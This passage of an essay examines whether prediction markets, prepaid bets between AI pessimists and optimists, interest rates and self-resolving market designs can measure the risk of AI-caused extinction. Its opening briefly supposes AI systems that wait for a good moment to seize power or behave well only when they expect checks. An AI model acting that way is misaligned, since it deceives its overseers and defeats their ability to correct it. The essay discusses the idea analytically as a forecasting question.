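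This demand is fair, but it applies to both sides. Someone who extends the pattern of past disasters to AI also has to explain why it should hold, because a system that plans ahead might wait for a good moment to act, and a virus doesn't. The no-warning claim can also be partly tested. It becomes less plausible if weaker systems keep making clumsy attempts to gain power that people notice and stop, and more plausible if researchers find systems that behave well only when they expect someone to check.

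## Can bettors on extinction be paid before it happens?

Markets on smaller disasters still pay nobody for being right about extinction itself. A private bet can come closer to rewarding a correct prediction if the optimist pays the pessimist now. The pessimist then pays back a larger sum if humanity still exists on an agreed date. If AI kills everyone before then, the pessimist has had the use of the money and never has to repay it.

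### Three prepaid bets

The best-known bet of this kind is between Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan, an economist who finds the fear of AI-caused extinction fanciful. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 just before announcing the bet in January 2017 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* reprints the full terms, which count the world as still going if any biological humans are alive on the surface of the Earth. Caplan would therefore win even if AI had taken control and left a few people alive. He would also win if somebody deliberately used an AI under their own control to end the world, though he could not collect. He says he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

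In spring 2024, Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to favour animal charities, made a much larger bet with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. Grilo gave PauseAI €10,000. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Grilo guessed that the risk of extinction was one in ten million a year, while Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance of extinction by shortly after January 2028.

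Colbourn has since made a second bet. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying him $250, for which Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. As of October 2026, none of the three bets has come due.

In each case, the pessimist has to pay back twice what they received, adjusted for inflation, so the real annual interest rate on a bet lasting T years is 2^(1/T) − 1.

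| Bet | Paid in advance | Real repayment | Due | Real interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | About 21% |

Caplan says only that the 2026 bet lasts less than four years, so the interest is at least 19%, and 21% if he paid in May.

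### Why a bank loan does the same job

A bank loan, like the bet, won't have to be repaid if humanity goes extinct. So if the pessimist can borrow the same sum from a bank, she only has to compare what she would owe under each arrangement if the world doesn't end. She should choose the smaller debt, whether she thinks extinction is 1% or 99% likely.

Yudkowsky's $200 rises with inflation, so if inflation averages 2.5% over the 13 years, he will owe about $276. A $100 bank loan at 6% would have been cheaper, if he could get one, since it would grow to $213 over the same period.

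The optimist's belief about extinction also cancels out of his decision, as it does when a profit-seeker decides whether to buy NO. If Yudkowsky pays, Caplan comes out ahead as long as his other investments earn less than 5.5% a year after inflation. He acknowledges this, calling the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

Grilo's calculation was similar. He expected shares to earn 5% a year after inflation, which would have turned €10,000 into about €12,000. To match that, he needed to receive 60% of the €20,000 on average, and he expected to receive 90%. That estimate depended far more on Colbourn's honesty and finances than on the chance of extinction.

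Yudkowsky had encountered this objection long before his own bet. In 2007 he proposed a market in which people who expected an early apocalypse would receive a yearly payment until their predicted date, then pay back twice as much each year. The economist Robin Hanson replied that such a market would only reproduce interest rates. These already reflect both people's impatience and their doubts about whether anyone will have to repay, and the two are hard to separate. Yudkowsky added a note accepting that the idea wouldn't work.

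### What accepting a bet reveals

A bet is more informative if the pessimist has no cheaper way to borrow. She then chooses between the bet and not borrowing at all, and her choice depends on both how likely she thinks extinction is and how much she wants money now.

Let x be her probability of extinction before the due date, and d the extra real return she would want for waiting a year for money. Repaying 2 in T years has an expected cost to her today of 2(1 − x)/(1 + d)ᵀ. She should accept 1 now if that cost is below 1. The table gives the lowest x at which each bet is worth taking.

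| Extra return she wants for waiting a year | 2017 bet | 2024 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 10% | Any belief | 29% |
| 21% | Any belief | Any belief |

If someone accepted the 2024 terms, an onlooker can therefore infer that they put the probability above 42%, unless they needed cash badly enough to accept whatever they believed.

When the bet became public, critics told Colbourn he could do strictly better by taking out a loan and donating it. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, but that he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. By the due date, a €10,000 loan would grow to about €14,200 at 10% or €16,700 at 15%, both well below €20,000 plus inflation. But with this kind of loan, the lender can sell the borrower's cryptocurrency if its price falls too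 far.

He said he bet mainly to show how serious he was and to challenge people who dismissed the risk to back their opinion with money. He had offered to bet up to $250,000, and would have preferred an opponent who thought the whole subject was nonsense. He also thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 could do more than twice as much good as money given in 2028, which is a reason to accept the terms even if extinction is fairly unlikely.

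Some people fairly objected that bets made for publicity make bets in general less informative about beliefs. Such a bet can still carry some information if it costs more for people who don't believe the claim they are betting on. Leaving inflation aside, the bet costs Colbourn about €5,800 more than the 10% loan if the world survives, and nothing more if it doesn't. Someone who gives extinction a 50% chance therefore expects to pay €2,900 for the publicity, while someone who gives it a 1% chance expects to pay about €5,700. The sceptic expects to pay about twice as much, but that may not deter one who badly wants attention.

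### Can the pessimist spend the money?

A prepaid bet helps the pessimist only if she uses the money before extinction. To be sure of repaying €20,000 in 2027, a pessimist earning 4% after inflation would have to set aside €17,300 in 2024, which is more than the €10,000 the optimist paid her. Saving for repayment therefore reduces what she gains if she is right.

If she spends everything instead, she may be unable to repay the optimist. He could ask for security, such as a claim on her house, but then she couldn't spend that wealth. Colbourn looked for a solution and found none that he liked. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable, and having a third party hold the money would also have tied it up. Grilo ended up relying mainly on Colbourn's reputation.

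Defenders of these bets reply that the pessimist doesn't need to keep the money on hand. She could spend it now and repay it from later earnings, perhaps with a year's grace after the due date. Even money she doesn't spend is useful as a cushion against bad luck. These replies work for $100, which Yudkowsky could presumably find easily in 2030. They are much less convincing for a sum that would take years to earn back. A small bet, meanwhile, is weak evidence of how strongly somebody holds a belief.

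A person's total borrowing should be better evidence of whether they expect extinction than any single bet. Someone who expects the world to end should take the cheapest loans first, then more expensive ones, and then prepaid bets once those are the best offer left. Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he concludes that people with this worry don't take their own view seriously.

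His challenge has some force against people who are nearly certain of extinction, but less against everyone else. Someone who puts extinction at 20% over the next ten years should treat the interest rate on a loan as about 2.2 percentage points lower than stated, because her chance of surviving each year is 0.8^(1/10), or about 97.8%. That might justify a somewhat larger mortgage, but not debts that would ruin her in the 80% of cases where she lives. People who are worried about extinction may also care more about preventing it than about enjoying themselves, and a reputation for defaulting wouldn't help them prevent it. During the Cold War, many people feared nuclear war without running up debts, and few would say their fear was insincere.

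### Betting on a moratorium instead

In August 2026, a writer on LessWrong suggested that pessimists could avoid these difficulties by betting on events that make survival more likely, such as a federal moratorium on new data centres in the United States. If the moratorium passes, the pessimist wins money and expects to live long enough to spend it. If it doesn't, she loses money she thinks she would probably have had little time to use.

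Suppose she and an optimist agree that a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing. The optimist expects humanity to survive either way, so a YES share is worth 10 cents to him. She gives humanity a 90% chance with a moratorium and 50% without one. The chance that it passes, given that humanity survives, is then

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.167

She should therefore be willing to pay almost 17 cents, for the same reason that profit-seekers overprice a treaty to halt AI. Both sides would trade at 13 cents, and both would be alive to settle the bet in most of the futures they care about.

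This bet solves the payment problem, but at best it shows how much a trader thinks the moratorium would help, not how likely she thinks extinction is. Another pessimist, who puts survival at 45% with a moratorium and 25% without, would pay the same price as the first, because the price depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. Yet the first pessimist's overall probability of extinction is 46% and the second's is 73%. Somebody who puts survival at 10% with or without a moratorium would pay 10 cents, like the optimist.

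Onlookers would also have to know how likely she thinks the moratorium is, since she would pay the same 17 cents if she simply thought it was more likely to pass. If many pessimists bet this way, the price would become a worse forecast of the moratorium. Respondents to the proposal also doubted that money is always worth more after a good policy. If the policy led to safe AI that made most goods abundant, a payout might hardly matter.

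### What extinction should do to interest rates

Interest rates are a problem for prepaid bets, but some economists think they are also evidence of whether people expect extinction, even without a contract that mentions it. If enough people with enough wealth expected extinction, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge higher rates.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this argument with a standard equation,

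r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and g is the growth people expect. The factor σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a poor present and a rich future. The term ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, and it includes the yearly chance that they will die. A 3% yearly risk of extinction should therefore add about three percentage points to r.

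An AI boom should also raise interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

Interest rates are a sensible place to look for extinction risk because the risk cancels out of most other price comparisons. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows this for any two assets that pay on the same date. If money is worthless after extinction, a higher chance of extinction reduces both prices by the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. The risk affects only the trade-off between money today and money later, which interest rates measure.

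In the earlier forum version of their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that long-term real interest rates were low. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or investors were badly wrong, in which case somebody could profit by betting that rates would rise.

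Unlike a YES share, such a bet can pay before extinction, but only if other investors become worried first. If AI kills everyone without warning, rates may never rise, and the person who foresaw it makes nothing. Someone who buys YES in Dillard's market hoping to resell it faces the same difficulty.

### Could rates distinguish 1% from 14%?

If investors believed Dillard's price of 14% and assumed the risk was spread evenly up to 2100, the annual risk would be about 0.2%, which would raise real interest rates by 0.2 percentage points. A 1% risk would raise them by just over 0.01 points. Between March and December 2022, the American 30-year real rate moved about eight times as much as that 0.2-point rise, for reasons that probably had little to do with extinction. Even if the whole 14% risk fell within the next 30 years, it would raise real rates by only half a point.

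Interest rates are better evidence against a high near-term risk. A 13% chance of extinction within five years, the price of Yudkowsky's Manifold question at the start of 2025, should add about 2.8 percentage points to a five-year interest rate. If investors as a group believed that, the increase would be hard to miss. But as Chow and colleagues note, asset prices roughly reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs. If people who own 1% of all wealth expected extinction within five years and everyone else ignored the risk, the effect would be too small to distinguish from ordinary rate movements.

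The evidence is also stronger for growth than for existential risk. Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and the academic version adds data on inflation forecasts from 89 countries. They found essentially no existing evidence on how existential risk affects rates, and rely mainly on how individuals respond to their own chances of dying. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

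These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect a shorter life. However, a patient who has tested positive has far better grounds for her belief than an investor who has read an argument about AI. Expecting a disaster that people survive can have the opposite effect, because people save more to prepare for it. An investor who fears that AI will cause chaos but not extinction may buy safe bonds, which pushes interest rates down.

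### Why a change in rates is hard to read

Fear of extinction and optimism about growth both raise interest rates, so even a large rise wouldn't show that investors feared extinction. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives a third possible cause. If people expect AI to take over human work, and expect the benefits to go to those who already own wealth, they will compete for wealth beforehand. In his model, this raises interest rates to between 10% and 16% with no risk of extinction.

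Low rates are no easier to interpret. Decker (2025) argues in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that AI might make goods better instead of just more plentiful. If a dollar buys something much more enjoyable in 2040, people have a reason to save it until then, and rates could fall as advanced AI approaches. Blockworks describes a second paper by Maresca in which the rate on safe assets drops to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Someone using both of Maresca's models could treat almost any interest rate as consistent with powerful AI.

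So far, interest rates have fallen in response to AI, which few people expected. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around the dates of 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that this is a puzzle, because in theory the prospect of either abundance or extinction should push long-term rates up.

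In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome means extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters.

The second reading is hard to believe. If the falls were permanent, the 30 releases together would have reduced that probability by about 2.9 points, so investors must have put it at 2.9% a year or more beforehand, which is roughly a one in four chance per decade. But real rates were below 2% at the end of 2022, too low to include a risk that large unless something else was holding them down.

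Several other explanations have nothing to do with extinction. Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that progress in AI may improve the government's expected finances and so make its bonds safer, which would lower yields even if investors expected faster growth. AI might also shift wealth towards rich households, which save more. Andrews and Farboodi say that their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They think investors take AI's potential to transform the economy seriously, but that is a much weaker conclusion than an estimate of extinction risk.

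In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates haven't yet risen to reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth.

### Tickets to a shelter

Hanson has proposed a new asset that would keep its value almost until extinction. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a shelter in a mine, with years of food and power, that always houses forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. Each ticket would entitle its holder to an amateur place on a given date, and traders could buy and sell tickets years ahead. If a disaster began to seem more likely, ticket prices would rise, and a holder who had foreseen it could sell at a profit before it happened.

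Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates and on how rich people were. To correct for this, Hanson would also sell matching tickets to an ordinary holiday resort, and *Compare Refuge, Resort* explains that traders could exchange one kind for the other. Suppose people would give 500 resort tickets for a place in the shelter once disaster struck, and none at any other time. If one shelter ticket trades for one resort ticket beforehand, traders think the chance of a disaster on that date is about 0.2%. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed exchange rate, since it would be 2% if people would give only 50 resort tickets.

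Hanson would also let people trade tickets that are valid only after a stated event, such as a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and Russia. The relative prices of tickets to shelters of different strengths could show how severe a disaster traders expected. Ticket sales wouldn't cover the scheme's cost, so outsiders would have to subsidize it.

*Bets on an Extreme Future* notes that the tickets are informative only about disasters in which shelters help, holders have time to reach them, and the staff still honour the tickets. A commenter on Hanson's proposal expected people in power to confiscate the tickets in a crisis. The tickets might be useful for a pandemic or a nuclear war, but an AI that set out to kill everyone would have to kill the people in the mine too, and if it succeeded, a ticket would be worth no more than a YES share.

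## Can a market pay traders without knowing the outcome?

A market on AI-caused extinction could pay traders based on something they can observe while they are alive, such as a later price, a survey result or another person's forecast. Manifold's users have tried simple versions of this, and economists have designed more careful ones.

### Markets that cancel themselves

Yudkowsky's question on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030 is due to resolve N/A at the start of 2027, which will undo every trade. Under the rules, profits and losses are "reflected in your current wealth" until then. A trader who buys 1,000 YES shares at an average of M$0.13 and sells them at M$0.20 makes M$70, which she can immediately bet on other questions.

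But she can't keep the M$70. The cancellation reverses her sale as well as her purchase, so Manifold takes the M$70 back in January 2027. In effect, the traders who lost have given her an interest-free loan. If she can make 3% a month elsewhere, she earns about M$30 from holding the loan for a year, but only M$6.50 if she gets it in October 2026, three months before the cancellation. The reward for predicting the price therefore shrinks as the cancellation approaches.

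The rule removes the bias against YES, because people who hold YES or NO shares to the end get their stakes back. But it doesn't tie the price to the risk of extinction, because traders still only have to predict what others will pay.

A platform could make the profits permanent by settling one market at the price of another. Astral Codex Ten suggested this in January 2026 for markets on how the economy would do if a given party won an election. Traders in a second set of markets would bet on what the first set's prices would be the day before the vote. A similar share on extinction could pay the price of YES in Dillard's market on 1 January 2028, so both sides would get paid soon. However, the election markets eventually resolve on real economic figures, which gives their traders a reason to get the price right, and traders in Dillard's market have no such reason before 2100. Anyone who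 held enough of the new shares would also gain by pushing up the YES price in Dillard's market on the last day.

*If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* reverses this use of cancellation by resolving N/A only if everyone is dead. Its possible answers include an international moratorium, an AI winter and a benign superintelligence. Traders can collect in every case the question covers, so its prices should be more meaningful. But they don't measure the probability of extinction, because someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could agree on every price.

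### Asking the survivors

The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* plans to settle it by asking experts in 2100 what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. (If the creator is dead by then, whoever runs the market should hold the same poll.)

One commenter expected the experts' hindsight bias to be "enormous". Another replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which they also survived, without that bias. But even a panel without hindsight bias could mislead traders, because it can meet only if humanity survives.

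Suppose the evidence in 2023 suggested that advanced AI was equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that the risk of extinction was 50% if it was hard and 1% if it was easy. The right probability of extinction was therefore 25.5%. By 2100, a panel of experts knows which it was and reports 50% or 1%. But the panel can meet only if humanity survives, which has a 99% chance if AI is easy to control and a 50% chance if it is hard. The average report across the futures in which a panel meets is therefore 17.4%. Traders can be paid only in those futures, so their price should be about eight points too low, even though every panel tells the truth.

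The experts could avoid this by ignoring everything they had learned since 2023 and answering 25.5% in both cases. The question seems to ask for this, but it would be hard after 77 years of watching how AI turned out.

Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* uses a formula to try to correct for survival. In 2100, experts will describe humanity's chance of surviving from 2024 to 2100 with a beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters, alpha and beta, work like counts of successes and failures, and the average chance of survival is alpha / (alpha + beta). Seeing humanity survive adds one to alpha, so the market subtracts one from the experts' alpha before paying traders.

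If the experts report an alpha of 1.5 and a beta of 0.5, their estimate of extinction risk is 25%, and the correction raises it to 50%. If they report 9 and 1, it rises only from 10% to 11.1%. The formula removes the evidence that humanity survived, but not what people learned about why. Experts who have discovered that AI was easy to control might report 99 and 1, and subtracting one from alpha would raise their estimate only from 1% to 1.01%. The question's creator calls it a proof of concept, and three traders have taken part.

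Both questions also make traders wait until 2100. A survey can settle a market much sooner. Manifold's market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* depends on whether the median researcher in the next AI Impacts survey gives the worst outcome a probability above 5%. The price was 69% in May 2026. Whichever side wins can expect to collect, but traders can win by guessing how researchers will answer, without having any view on extinction themselves.

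### Paying people to agree

Paying one person based on another's answer is an old idea, but it is difficult to make truthful answers pay the most. Suppose many engineers each inspect an AI system in private. On average, 30% find it alarming and the rest find it reassuring. Each engineer's finding is evidence about what the others will find, so an alarmed engineer thinks a colleague has a 40% chance of being alarmed, while a reassured engineer thinks the chance is about 26%.

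The simplest scheme pays two engineers if their answers match. An alarmed engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that her colleague will say "reassuring", so she expects to earn more by saying it too, even though the organizer wants to know her real view.

Peer prediction, which Miller et al. introduced in 2005, fixes this by treating each answer as a forecast of a colleague's answer. If an engineer says "alarming", the organizer records a 40% chance that her colleague will also say "alarming". If she says "reassuring", the organizer records a 26% chance that her colleague will say "alarming". The organizer scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Under squared error, an alarmed engineer expects to lose 0.240 if she is honest and 0.260 if she lies, as long as her colleague is honest.

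However, the organizer has to know the 40% and the 26% in advance. There is also a second equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no engineer can gain by being the only one to change. If all the engineers say "reassuring" whatever they find, each loses only 0.066, while honest engineers lose 0.206 on average. Later designs make this kind of collusion less attractive, but usually by comparing people's answers over many similar tasks, according to *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023). That comparison is hard to make for human extinction, because there is only one such event to ask about.

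Polymarket already settles disputed resolutions by paying people to agree with each other. Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA stake their coins and vote, and the losing side forfeits its coins to the winners. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a Keynesian beauty contest in which everyone tries to vote with the majority. The method usually works because the true answer is the easiest one for strangers to agree on.

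Settling a market by vote failed on a Polymarket question about whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States. An apparent agreement had fallen apart, but people who held YES shares pushed for a YES vote while few others were paying attention. Two minutes before voting closed, a Polymarket employee recommended NO. The voters had no time to switch, so Polymarket changed its recommendation to YES, which won with 99% of the vote. Voters on extinction wouldn't have a fact like the failed deal to agree on, so they might settle on the current price or a round number.

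### Truth serum and reciprocal scoring

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the organizer to know anything in advance. Each person answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and separately rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose people say whether they think the risk of AI-caused extinction is above 10%. They predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Each yes answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or +0.41, and each no scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. A worried person treats her worry as a sign that others are worried too, so she expects more yes answers than a sceptic does and thinks the crowd's prediction will be too low. Her best answer is therefore yes, and by the same reasoning a sceptic's best answer is no.

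The truth serum works only if people learn something about the crowd from their own opinions. If everybody already knows that exactly 30% are worried, both answers score ln(1), or zero, and nobody gains by answering honestly or dishonestly. The two sides in the eight-week debate of 2023 knew each other's positions well, so the truth serum would have given them very little incentive to be honest.

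Reciprocal scoring, a simpler method, rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts. The 2022 tournament used it for distant dates, and Karger and colleagues published a test of it in 2021. The method should produce honest forecasts if each group expects the other to find the right answer. But someone who expects the other group to be wrong will score better by predicting its mistake.

Srinivasan and colleagues say that few experiments have tested methods of this kind, including the 2021 one, and that the results are mixed and depend on details such as how much effort participants make and whether they can all settle on the same uninformative answer.

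### How a self-resolving market works

The methods above collect opinions but don't combine them into a price. Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that does both. People arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and make one forecast of their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of ending. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else is scored on whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one.

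Let p be the forecast she found, q the one she left, and r the final report. Her score is

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The market pays each trader by the logarithmic score, with the final report in place of the outcome. If the final report is 12%, a trader's score is 12% of what she would get if extinction happened plus 88% of what she would get if it did not. If she had raised the forecast from 5% to 10%, her score would be 0.12 × ln(2) + 0.88 × ln(0.90/0.95), or +0.036. With a final report of 4%, it would be −0.024. She breaks even at a final report of about 7.2%.

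| Final report | Score for moving 5% to 10% | Score for moving 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | −0.024 | −0.110 |
| 12% | +0.036 | +0.015 |
| 20% | +0.095 | +0.140 |

The organizer multiplies the scores by a sum of money. With a sum of $100, the trader would win $3.56 if the final report is 12% and lose $2.42 if it is 4%. Each person's score starts from the forecast the previous person left, so the scores add up to what one person would score for moving the forecast from the opening value to the last scored one. If the market opens at 5% and the final report is 12%, all the scored traders together can gain at most $3.77. The organizer has to put up that money and the flat fees.

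The organizer also chooses how long the market should last by setting the chance that it ends after each report. If she wants about 100 scored traders and a flat fee for the last 20, she sets that chance to 1/120. Each trader then has a 15% chance of being among the last 20. Traders can't know whether they are, so they have to report as though their reports will be scored.

The same design can use ordinary shares. When the market ends, the organizer resolves it to the probability in the final report, as creators on Manifold can already do.

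A market like this could end within weeks, so traders would give up almost no interest. If the final report was 12%, someone who had bought YES on extinction at 5 cents would collect 12 cents while everyone was still alive. This would fix both defects in Dillard's market, the missing YES payout and the long wait for NO.

### Why honesty should pay

If a trader could not affect the final report, her best move would be to state the probability she expected it to contain. Under the assumptions of Srinivasan and colleagues, that should be the probability she believes, as long as she is honest and the others believe her. Later traders will add information she doesn't have, but she can't predict whether it would raise or lower her estimate, because if she could, she would already have changed it.

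However, a trader can affect the final report, because later traders learn from hers. Suppose the forecast of extinction is 20%, and each trader gets a private hint that is either alarming or reassuring. Alarming hints reach 60% of traders if extinction is coming and 40% if it isn't. A reassuring hint would lower an honest trader's forecast to 14.3%, and an alarming one would raise it to 27.3%.

If her hint is reassuring and the final trader will copy her, she scores 0.011 for honestly reporting 14.3%, but 0.015 for pretending her hint was alarming and reporting 27.3%. The lie scores higher because it moves the forecast further and nobody contradicts it.

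Now suppose three more honest traders, each with their own hint, report before the market ends. Their hints are more likely to be reassuring than her lie suggests, so their reports tend to bring the forecast back down. If she lies, the final report now averages 26.1% and her expected score falls to 0.010. Her expected score for honesty is still 0.011, so she no longer gains by lying.

The market doesn't score the last few traders because too few people trade after them to correct a lie. Three later traders are enough in this example, but the paper's general formula, which covers every starting forecast, requires six for hints of this strength.

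If people's hints can be more finely graded, they can tell smaller lies and the market needs more traders. The organizer may not know how finely graded the hints are, but she can instead limit how far anyone's report can pull the expected final report away from what that person believes. If the hints are as weak as 60 to 40, this limit shrinks by 2% with each later trader, and it takes 149 later traders to get it below one percentage point. If they are as strong as 80 to 20, it shrinks by 20% with each later trader, and it takes 21.

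The market has other equilibria besides honest reporting. In one, everyone repeats the opening forecast regardless of what they know, and everyone scores zero, which is less than honest traders can expect. This partly answers the worry about beauty contests, since people who only echo the price earn nothing. In another, traders swap the labels, so that everyone who believes 10% reports 90%. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible because strangers would all have to adopt the same reversed code.

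### What if the crowd shares no starting point?

The proof relies on five assumptions. Traders must be rational and care only about their average winnings. They must start from a common prior, meaning they would all give the same probability if they had the same information. Each trader's forecast must reveal exactly what she has learned. The traders' pieces of information must be independent of one another once we know the truth, so that two traders never share a mistake. Each trader must know something useful, but not enough for her report to settle the question.

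People who disagree about AI extinction don't seem to have a common prior. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with a common prior must have equal estimates once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on. In the eight-week debate, the sceptics and the worried experts learned each other's estimates and arguments in detail, and finished at 0.12% and 20%. They may also not have been perfectly rational, but different priors are the simplest explanation.

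Suppose a self-resolving market stands at 1%. Nine in ten of its traders are sceptics whose honest estimate is 0.4%, and the rest are worried traders whose honest estimate is 20%. Nobody has private information or changes her mind after seeing another report. A worried trader therefore expects the final report to average 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%. Her expected score is −0.137 if she reports 20% and +0.007 if she reports 2.4%.

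She should hide her belief, and so should the sceptics. Once everybody reports 2.4%, the final report will also be 2.4%, since the last trader doesn't know she is last. If traders had instead expected 8%, they would all have reported 8%, and the final report would have matched. The market would reward whoever guessed the convention first, and readers could learn very little from the price about what either camp believed.

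I don't think the accuracy of election markets is a good defense of a self-resolving market on extinction, which has to rely on a common prior because there is no result to rely on. The two kinds of market do need almost the same assumptions. Srinivasan and colleagues say that only the fifth, about how informative each trader must be, departs from the standard set, and election prices are fairly accurate even though election traders don't share a common prior either. But an election trader with an unusual opinion can ignore the majority, because she expects the result to prove her right. In a self-resolving market, she has to persuade the majority before the market ends.

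### Shared evidence and weak evidence

Traders on AI risk also share much of their evidence. Suppose the forecast is 14% and ten traders, reporting in turn, have all read the same alarming paper, which justifies raising the odds by half. The forecast should rise to 19.6%. If every trader mistakes the earlier reports for separate discoveries and raises the odds by half again, it reaches 90%. Real traders would probably become suspicious long before that, but they would have to guess how much of each other's evidence was new. In an election market, traders who kept raising the odds would lose money when the result came in, but here they may profit because their payment depends on the final report.

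The other difficulty is that most people know very little about the risk. At a forecast of 14%, an honest trader with a 60 to 40 hint can expect to score about 0.010, or roughly $1 if the organizer multiplies scores by $100. With a 51 to 49 hint, she can expect about one cent. Srinivasan and colleagues leave open what happens when learning takes effort. Almost nobody would study extinction risk for a month to earn a cent, and anyone who wanted to make a political point could easily afford to outbid those who did.

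The design also assumes that each person reports only once. On a website where people can open several accounts, a campaigner could raise the forecast and then use 200 accounts to hold it there. In the market with 100 scored traders, there is an 81% chance that one of those accounts would make the final report. If one did, she would have set the price and profited from her first move.

### Choosing who reports last

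Srinivasan and colleagues offer several variations that might help. One averages the last few reports instead of relying on one, which would reduce the damage from a careless or eccentric final trader. Another runs two markets with separate crowds and settles each by the other's final report. A trader then can't influence the report that decides her pay, but she has a reason to move her own report towards the common prior, because the other crowd hasn't seen her information. Each market also gathers only half of what people know.

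The organizer could also let trusted people make the final reports. Traders who expect those people to be honest and well informed should be honest too. For the effect of a health policy, one of the paper's intended uses, nearly everyone might accept some group of statisticians. For AI extinction, choosing the group would come close to choosing the price. A panel of the debate's sceptics would have ended the market near 0.1%, and a panel of its worried experts near 20%. With a mixed panel, the final price would depend mostly on how many of each the organizer chose.

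Researchers remain interested in paying for forecasts before anyone can check them. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide system in which people and AI models would register forecasts about the next few decades. The system would settle checkable forecasts against the facts and assess the rest using peer prediction, comparisons with rival forecasters, early warning signs and later market prices. It would label the results of these other methods as provisional and keep them apart from observed facts, so that nobody mistakes a self-reinforcing story for reality. A self-resolving price on extinction would need the same label, and a YES resolution could never remove it because nobody would be left to observe the outcome.

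Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to run experiments, both on questions with known answers and on questions without them. An experiment on questions that resolve within months could show whether the prices are accurate when people start from similar assumptions. For extinction, it would be more useful to recruit both worried traders and sceptics, ask each person privately for a probability, and then run the market. If the worried traders reported 20% in private and 3% in the market, the payments would have led them to predict the sceptics' answers instead of giving their own.
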